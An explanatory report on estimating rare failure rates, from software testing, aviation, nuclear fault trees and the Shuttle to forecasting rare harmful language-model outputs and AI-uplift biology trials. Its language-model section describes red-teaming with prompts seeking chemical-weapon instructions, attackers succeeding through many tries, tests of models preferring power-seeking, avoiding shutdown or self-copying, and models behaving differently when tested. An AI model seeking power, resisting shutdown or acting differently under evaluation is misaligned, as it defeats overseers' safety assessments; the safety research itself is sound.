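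Engineers can also have separate teams write the same program and use the majority output. If the versions failed independently, joint failures would be extremely rare. Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. At very low failure rates, testing can't establish independence. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure, even though joint failures would be hundreds of times more common than independence implies.

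### What a clean record predicts

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) expressed the problem as predicting how likely a program is to run for another t hours without failing, given that it has already done so for t hours.

Suppose an assessor starts with no reason to favour any failure rate over another. After t hours without a failure, the weight on each rate λ is proportional to e^(−λt), which is the chance of a clean record at that rate. The chance of surviving another s hours at that rate is e^(−λs). Averaging over all the rates gives

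chance of no failure in the next s hours = t / (t + s)

A run without failure supports only even odds of another run of the same length without failure. For a 95% chance, the past record must be 19 times as long as the period ahead, so a thousand hours without failure are enough for only the next 53. If engineers ran 100 copies of a program for a year without a failure, the chance of completing a further billion hours without one would be less than 0.1%.

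An assessor with good reasons to trust the program can start from a more favourable assumption and reach a more favourable conclusion. Most of the confidence then comes from those reasons rather than from the test.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reviewed the argument almost 20 years later and thought it still held. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate much longer periods of operation. But as the simulated record grows, other doubts matter more, such as whether the software that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted. They also denied having proposed a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can do.

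Ashmore, who worked at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, showed in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though he thought it unlikely to be practical in all cases. He therefore expected that standards would not require quantification, and that developers who only follow the standard could miss chances to reduce risk.

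### How aviation sets limits

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) bases the allowed probability of a failure on its severity. *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 2024) gives the current limits and describes one acceptable way for manufacturers to comply with the FAA's safety rule for aircraft systems.

| Severity | Example of the effect | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
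| No safety effect | inconvenience to passengers | no limit |
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | much more work for the crew, possible injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | a few people other than the flight crew killed or seriously injured | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion |

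Each step in severity from minor to catastrophic divides the allowed probability by 100. Manufacturers don't have to calculate a probability for minor failures, because the FAA accepts that ordinary industry practice keeps them within the limit.

For catastrophic failures there is a second rule. No single failure may cause one, and designers must assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however reliable it is. So a catastrophe must require at least two failures, each of which can be common enough to measure. The FAA gives the example of a hidden fault that is present 1/1,000 of the time, combined with another failure that occurs once per million flight hours:

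1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 in a billion

No one has to observe a billion hours to support this figure, but the multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. The rule also protects people only if the manufacturer correctly identifies the catastrophic failures, and Boeing did not do so for the 737 MAX.

Meeting the numerical limit isn't always enough. The FAA treats the calculation as part of the evidence, alongside engineering judgment, because the inputs and assumptions are uncertain. It also considers assigning probabilities to mistakes by pilots or mechanics currently infeasible, so manufacturers must instead show that the crew will notice a warning and have a reasonable chance of acting on it in time.

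The FAA says that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible because engineers can't identify every state the system could be in. It instead accepts *development assurance*, a disciplined process for preventing and finding errors, with stricter requirements for software whose failure would do more harm. The main industry standard, DO-178, has five levels. At the highest, for software that could contribute to a catastrophe, developers must trace the code back to written requirements, and their tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The standard does not assign a failure probability to any level.

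Littlewood and Strigini found this unsatisfactory. In their view, regulators were demanding an extremely low failure probability and then, because nobody could demonstrate it, accepting evidence that didn't establish it. Some engineers they respected also disliked existing practice, but thought it infeasible to put probabilities on design faults, and saw the demand for such figures as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-deception. Others said the fact that testing was impossible proved the existing approach was right. Littlewood and Strigini replied that deciding which practices produce safer systems is itself a question about probabilities. They suggested that good development practice is mainly evidence for a different claim, that the program contains no dangerous faults at all. An assessor might be 90% confident of that and still have no idea how often the program would fail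 if it did contain such faults.

Airliners have a good safety record under this system, but people wrote their software to detailed specifications. The record is much weaker evidence about software whose behaviour nobody specified in detail.

### Integrity levels in other industries

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety systems that use electronics or software, except in aviation and medical equipment. Under it, engineers estimate the risk and reduce it until it is acceptable. Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, explains that this approach was new in the late 1990s. Engineers had previously tried to find and fix everything that could go dangerously wrong.

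It does this with four *safety integrity levels*, or SILs. The standard limits dangerous failures per hour for systems that have to work continuously, and the chance of failing when needed for systems that act only when something else has gone wrong, such as an emergency shutdown system. The table gives the highest failure rate allowed at each level and, using the rule of three, the failure-free record needed to show with 95% confidence that a system meets it.

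| Level | Continuous use: highest failure rate | Clean record needed | Use on demand: highest failure probability | Clean record needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 34 years | 1 in 10 | 30 demands |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 340 years | 1 in 100 | 300 demands |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 3,400 years | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 34,000 years | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 demands |

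A shutdown system could plausibly go through 30,000 simulated emergencies, so testing alone can show that it meets SIL 4 if the simulation is realistic. Some nuclear plants have much stricter requirements. Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor needed a failure probability of 1 in 10 million per demand, and that the later UK EPR design required 1 in a billion. Testing would have to cover 30 million demands without a failure for Sizewell B and three billion for the EPR.

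According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing when validating SIL 4 software, while another recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way. Developers therefore also follow a list of recommended practices for each level. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini were astonished that users of the standard still couldn't agree on what following those practices shows about the finished system's reliability.

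Extending the standard to AI is harder still. In January 2024, ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI in safety systems, TR 5469, which offers guidance but imposes no requirements. It sorts AI technologies into those that existing safety standards can cover, those that the standards can cover with additional methods, and those for which no adequate methods are known. The two organisations then started a project to write a technical specification, TS 22440.

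Engineers can't inspect a neural network for faults as they would ordinary code. Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. They would like the same for advanced AI, and argue that it will require new kinds of systems that developers can prove are safe. Until such systems exist, assessments of today's models have to rely more heavily on testing, which is weakest for rare failures.

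### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

Suppose a developer tries 1,000 prompts designed to make a chatbot give instructions for a chemical weapon, and all of them fail. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of such prompts could still succeed. If users then try 100,000 similar prompts, as many as 300 might work.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to get more information from the failed prompts. A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed on another attempt. The researchers call the chance that a given prompt produces the harmful output its *elicitation probability*. Failed prompts can differ greatly on this measure, and the highest values show how close the model came to producing the harmful output.

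Measuring such small chances by running the model repeatedly would be slow. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Researchers can therefore calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer by multiplying the probabilities of its successive pieces, without seeing the model produce it.

Their method then extrapolates from the highest values. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for large n a quantity derived from Q(n) should follow a straight line:

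−log(−log Q(n)) = a + b × log n

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend it to larger n. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after one of the three standard patterns that extreme values can follow.

Suppose, for example, that the best prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of success, and the best in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts, to 10⁻²·⁶⁷ for 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about one in 60, for 100,000. Small errors in the test can change the forecast considerably. If the first measurement had been 1 in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the forecast for the best prompt in 100,000 would be only about one in 360.

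### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to predict the results for larger numbers of prompts, then checked those predictions against the rest. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested only Anthropic's models.

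They forecast the elicitation probability of the most effective prompt, the share of prompts whose elicitation probability would exceed a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful answer if each prompt ran once. For comparison, they fitted a simpler log-normal curve to all the test results instead of just the highest ones. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

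| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Most effective prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, which is large, although these probabilities can vary over many powers of ten. The errors were also very uneven. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts for the most effective prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value. If that covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. When they used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000, the share within a factor of ten rose to 86%.

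The direction of the error also matters, because an underestimate may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk from the most effective prompt in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve.

The risk in the last row of the table is easy to overlook because no single prompt looks dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. An attacker who can keep trying can therefore succeed without a prompt that works reliably.

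These tests mostly counted only one exact wording as harmful, but a real model could give the same instructions in many ways. So in a smaller test with 10,000 prompts, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and looked for a keyword that would indicate useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

They also used the method on behaviour that no user had asked for. They gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as telling it to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. When no instructions in the test sample had made the model prefer the bad answer, the method's forecasts of the highest probability of that answer were wrong by 0.14 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The log-normal curve's average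 error was 0.18. When the researchers combined answers across random sets of ten questions, the two methods had similar errors. But a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to what it does when it can act freely.

### From thousands of prompts to billions

The largest forecasts covered 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, but popular chatbots process billions, and a billion is a million times as many as a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues expect the same line to continue to that scale, but they couldn't check this because it would have meant generating millions or billions of prompts. When they used forecasts in red-teaming to choose which model should write the attack prompts, the method tended to overestimate the risk, and the error grew as they forecast further beyond the size of the test.

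The test prompts and the later prompts also came from the same source. Real attackers learn from failed attempts and share what works, and ordinary users find new uses for a model as it improves. A forecast based on past prompts is therefore little help in predicting how a model will respond to new techniques. Any inference from testing to use fails if the model behaves differently when it is being tested.

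Developers can search for dangerous prompts directly by repeatedly altering a prompt to make the harmful output more likely. This may find failures that random sampling would miss, but it can also find prompts so strange that no user would write them. If the search finds nothing, it may have missed dangerous prompts that do exist.

Developers can also continue forecasting after release. By tracking the highest elicitation probability among the prompts people actually write, a developer could see that a harmful answer is becoming more likely before the model gives one. The developer could correct the forecast as more prompts arrive, but would still need to notice the trend and act on it before the first serious failure.

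## Fault trees and event trees

Nuclear meltdowns are too rare for engineers to measure their frequency directly. But pumps, valves and power supplies fail often enough to count, and engineers can combine those counts to estimate how often an accident would occur, even if it has never happened.

Suppose a plant's cooling system leaks once every ten years on average. The plant has two backup pumps, either of which could prevent an accident, and each fails to start 1 time in 100. An *event tree* works forward from the leak through the success or failure of each pump.

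| First pump | Second pump | Rate per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| starts | on standby | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 | safe |
| fails | starts | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00099 | safe |
| fails | fails | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 | accident |

If the pumps fail independently, the accident rate is 1 in 100,000 a year.

The figure of 1 in 100 may come from a *fault tree*, which works back from a failure to the combinations of smaller failures that would produce it. Suppose a pump won't start if its motor is broken (5 times in 1,000), if a valve is stuck (4 times in 1,000) or if it has no power (once in 1,000). Any one of these is enough, so the analyst adds the chances and gets 10 in 1,000, or 1 in 100. If an accident requires several failures together, the analyst multiplies their chances instead. Engineers draw the first case as an OR gate and the second as an AND gate.

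### Failures with a shared cause

Now suppose that both pumps use the same power supply. One in ten of each pump's failures then stops the other pump too. The chance that both fail is the chance of a power failure plus the chance that each pump fails for its own reasons:

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.001081

Multiplying by 0.1 leaks a year gives an accident rate of about 1 in 9,300 a year, almost 11 times the previous estimate. The power supply causes only 10% of pump failures but more than 92% of accidents. A third pump on the same supply would only reduce the rate to about 1 in 10,000, whereas a calculation that assumed independence would give 1 in 10 million.

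An analyst who has drawn the power supply on the diagram can see this problem. Other shared causes, such as a mechanic setting both valves wrongly on the same afternoon, are harder to spot, so analysts often have to guess what share of failures have a common cause. In this example, increasing the guess from 1% to 20% raises the estimated accident rate from about 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 4,800.

### The Reactor Safety Study

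In 1957, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. They had no comparable way to calculate how likely such an accident was. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and estimated the probability at about 1 in a million per reactor-year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

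Fifteen years later the AEC tried to work it out. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led a team of 60 people for three years. By the time they finished, the NRC had taken over as regulator, and it published their work as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400.

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so shutting a reactor down isn't enough to make it safe. Rasmussen's team drew event trees for losses of cooling water and for other disturbances that force a shutdown, such as a power cut. They used fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail, from data on pumps, pipes and valves and the likelihood of mistakes by operators and mechanics. They added up the probabilities of all the paths that ended in a melted core and got about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. For the 100 reactors that the US expected to have by 1980, that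 meant about one meltdown every 200 years on average.

The team then calculated the harm for 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and nearby population. They expected most meltdowns to kill nobody in the short term. For all 100 reactors together, they put the chance of an accident that soon killed 1,000 or more people at 1 in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. They estimated that their probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction.

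By then, commercial reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. By the rule of three, that record ruled out only meltdown rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The team's estimate was 300 times lower, and the additional confidence came entirely from the fault and event trees.

### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the figures, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the method sound. The group couldn't tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but was certain that the uncertainty was greater than a factor of five. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

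The reviewers found errors in both directions. The estimate was too high because Rasmussen's team had left out operators' ability to improvise during an emergency, as the staff of the Browns Ferry plant had done during a fire. But the team had probably undercounted common causes, and the reviewers weren't convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team thought. The team had also studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others.

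The harshest criticism concerned control rods, which stop the chain reaction. The team wanted to know how often three neighbouring rods would fail together, given that a single rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, all three fail 1 time in a trillion. If 1% of single failures have a cause that disables all three, the answer is 1 in a million. The team multiplied these two figures and took the square root:

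√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or 1 in a billion

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the same two figures is about 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times higher than the procedure's result. The lower figure also assumes that common causes don't exist, but the team needed to find out how often they occur.

Operating experience offered a better estimate for the shutdown system as a whole. During a test at a US-designed reactor in Germany, operators had found the system out of action, the only such case in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, a fault lasts two weeks on average before someone finds it. The chance that the system is out of action at a random moment is therefore

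1/659 × 2/52 ≈ 1 in 17,000,

four or five times higher than the team's estimate.

The electricity industry defended the study. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* drew on earlier reviews by the industry's research institute. It concluded that the study's figures were most likely much too high and that, if they were too low, they were off by less than a factor of four.

One of Lewis's colleagues, the physicist Frank von Hippel, raised a more basic doubt about whether such a calculation could ever give high confidence that the meltdown rate was far below the limit set by experience. The NRC told its staff to mention this difficulty whenever they compared nuclear power with other risks. In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement in which the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the overall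 risk estimate as reliable.

### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

NRC historian Thomas Wellock writes in *The Reactor Safety Study: The Birth, Death and Rebirth of PRA* that the Three Mile Island accident rescued the study. Rasmussen's team had named small leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and the accident involved both. Six months before it, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation didn't reflect this finding. The study's ranking of dangers was useful even though its estimate of the overall probability was in dispute.

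The accident did, however, count against the team's figure of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. According to *Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie* (1979), given a month before the accident, licensed US reactors had run for about 440 reactor-years. At the team's rate, the chance of a meltdown in that time was 440/20,000, or about 2%. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance would have been 36%. One accident can't establish a rate, but this one made the higher figures more believable.

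The team had expected a typical meltdown to kill nobody nearby, and the one at Three Mile Island didn't kill anyone nearby. But they had also expected the molten fuel to melt through the concrete floor, and at Three Mile Island it stayed inside the steel reactor vessel.

### Comparing the estimate with the record

The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year predicts one meltdown. The actual number depends on what counts, but the usual list includes Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima in 2011, where one tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors.

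| What is counted | Meltdowns | Reactor-years (approximate) | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US commercial reactors | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| World, without Chernobyl's type of reactor | 2 | 19,500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| World, Fukushima counted once | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| World, Fukushima counted three times | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| The same, plus three earlier partial meltdowns | 8 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,500 |

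Each row is a reasonable choice. Chernobyl's Soviet design was very different from the reactors Rasmussen's team studied, so someone testing their estimate might leave it out. The partial meltdowns, at Fermi 1 near Detroit and twice at Saint-Laurent in France, involved small amounts of fuel in other unusual designs. Counting Fukushima three times makes sense for predicting how many reactors will melt, but is misleading for a confidence interval because the three meltdowns weren't independent.

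Every count gives a higher rate than the team's estimate, by a factor of two to eight, but most are within the team's range of 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000. With three accidents, the exact Poisson method used for Waymo's crashes gives a range from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300, which includes the team's estimate of 1 in 20,000. The estimate has held up fairly well, given that the team had no meltdowns of this kind to count. The industry's view that the estimate was probably much too high has held up less well. If the rate were 1 in 100,000, the lowest in the team's range, the chance of three accidents by now would have been about 0.1%.

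Past rates may overstate today's risk, since operators made changes after each accident. Near misses, which the NRC calls precursors, can help show whether the changes worked. NUREG-1150, a later NRC study that modelled five plants, also included failures that engineers had understood less well in 1975, such as leaking pump seals and hidden dependencies between systems. The NRC still advised caution about any modelled rate below 1 in 100,000, because the model might leave something out. Designers of some newer reactors claim less than 1 in a million. Confirming that by the rule of three would take 3 million reactor-years without a meltdown, or about 7,500 years with 400 reactors.

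### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. He reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from managers. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

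*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that there were no large statistical trials to draw on. A safety officer used the record of similar rockets, whereas the managers' figure had no comparable basis. He had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 24, and he thought that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the rate down to 1 in 100.

NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, a rate of 1 in 68 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been 39%. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, that chance would have been about one in a million.

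Near the end of the programme, NASA used its accident model to estimate that the risk had fallen from about 1 in 10 on the first flights to about 1 in 90 on the last ones. So even the engineers had been too optimistic about the early Shuttle. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th flight. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 10, the chance of completing the first 24 flights safely would have been only 8%. NASA's retrospective figures also come from a model, built by analysts who knew about both accidents, but they fit the flight record far better than 1 in 100,000 does.

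### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculated probability depends on the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

X is the catastrophe, and A means the argument is sound. A safety report can provide only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound.

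Suppose a report claims that a catastrophe has a 1-in-a-billion chance of happening. You think there is 1 chance in 1,000 that the argument contains a serious flaw and, if it does, 1 chance in 1,000 of the catastrophe. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶

The probability is now 1 in a million, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

The same reasoning applies to the formula's own authors, as they acknowledge. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take the report at face value. The result is

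0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

or about 1 in 10 million, which is still 100 times the report's figure.

Some evidence supports the first 1 in 1,000. Biomedical journals retract about 6 papers in 100,000, but one analysis estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. A flaw can be in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

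The second 1 in 1,000 has much less support. Ord and colleagues accept that people have very little idea how likely a catastrophe is if the argument against it fails. Someone who would have put the chance at 1 in a billion without the argument can keep that figure, but then the argument has contributed nothing. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a tiny probability is unsupported than for replacing it. The chance of a flaw adds comparatively little to larger estimates.

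### The collider safety reports

Ord and colleagues wrote the paper during a dispute over particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven could create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. In 1999, Dar, De Rujula and colleagues used this argument to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

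Their argument had about 30 steps. Even if each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they calculated.

RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the reasoning that it was safe, in 2005. Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. They corrected for this and put the risk from colliders below 1 in a trillion per year. The flaw had not hidden a larger danger, but the experts who approved the experiment had missed the flaw.

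The next dispute was over whether the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, could create a black hole that would consume the Earth. Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments in 2008 that it would not. Any such black hole should evaporate at once. If it didn't, it should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If it was both stable and neutral, either it would grow too slowly to matter or others like it would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. Like backup pumps, each argument covers for the failure of the ones before it, but a mistaken assumption shared by all three would defeat them together.

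Giddings and Mangano gave no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. Estimates that low require more certainty about the physics than anyone can have.

Ord and colleagues calculated how unlikely a disaster would have to be for running the LHC to be acceptable. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people, so its probability must be below 1,000 ÷ 6.5 billion, or about 1 in 6.5 million. If there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They saw no good grounds for assuming a figure that low, and wanted further analysis before anyone treated the safety report as final.

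One objection is that this would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible mechanism by which it would, so dropping the pencil and not dropping it are equally likely to cause the disaster. This answers the pencil example but leaves open how plausible a mechanism has to be before it warrants a safety report.

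### Accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has a different objection. She argues that accidents in complex systems can happen even when every part works as designed, because the parts can interact in dangerous ways. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely explanation was that sensors registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as contact with the ground, and the software then shut off the engines about 40 metres up. The legs, sensors and software had all met their specifications, so making each one more reliable would not have saved the lander.

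Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from commands instead of parts. For each command, such as "shut off the engines", analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon. They then look for ways each of these errors could happen and design against them. The method doesn't produce a probability, and Leveson is sceptical of probabilities for software.

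Lewis and colleagues had already answered a similar criticism by arguing that fault-tree analysis can't be fundamentally flawed because it is only a way of applying logic. An analyst can put "software registers a jolt as a landing" into a tree as easily as "valve sticks". Rasmussen's team had included human error, which mattered as much as the stuck valve at Three Mile Island.

But an analyst has to think of the interaction before adding it to the tree, and an engineer who had thought of the lander's problem would have corrected the software instead of estimating how often it would fail. Lewis and colleagues also accepted that no tree can be complete, and that two-outcome branches are a poor fit for events like fires, which can be any size. STPA is probably the better way to look for interactions, but a fault tree can show a plant's owner whether a third pump or a separate power supply would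 prevent more accidents, which STPA can't do, if the data are good enough.

Touzet and colleagues think analysts could adapt fault trees and event trees to advanced AI. But Jackson and colleagues warn that both methods work best when engineers can list in advance most of the ways a system could fail, which nobody can yet do for a general-purpose AI model.

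## Trials and models of AI-assisted attacks

Engineers can fill in a reactor's fault tree with observed failure rates. No such rates exist for an AI-assisted pandemic, but researchers can study some of the steps needed to cause one. They test whether AI help makes volunteers more likely to complete a harmless version of a difficult step. The increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when they have AI help is called *uplift*. These trials can't measure how many people would attempt an attack or how far a disease would spread, so researchers estimate those through *elicitation*, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts.

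### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind, run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. Both could search the internet and watch videos, but only one could also use the latest AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

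The tasks followed the stages of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They knew what to produce but received no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether they completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who checked the samples didn't know which group had made them.

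Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and that difference was significant. But the researchers made at least ten comparisons, covering five outcomes in two sets of participants. If AI had no effect, ten independent comparisons would have a 22% chance of producing at least one result that strong.

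Participants with AI also tended to get further before they stopped, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step of a task has already completed the earlier ones.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also estimated an 85.5% chance that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

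The AI models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. More skilled users might have benefited more from the same models.

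### What the trial rules out

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have made novices anywhere from about a quarter as likely to succeed to more than twice as likely.

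The trial does rule out a very large effect under the same conditions. Forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed. If that had been the true rate, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The highest rate reasonably compatible with four successes is about 13%, based on an exact calculation like the one used for Waymo's crashes.

Real attackers would have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials and combine the steps into one project, none of which the trial included. But they might have more than eight weeks, some training in biology and better AI models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

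No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published by early October 2026. Anthropic has tested one of its 2026 models, Claude Mythos Preview, with PhD biologists, but they wrote plans instead of doing laboratory work. They scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, and even the best plans were not fully workable. This is evidence that the model helps experts write plans, but it doesn't show whether novices with a 2026 model would do better in the laboratory than novices did in 2025.

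### From the laboratory to an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 77 people to predict the trial's results and to say what those results would mean for the risk of a disease outbreak. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports their answers. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while the superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%.

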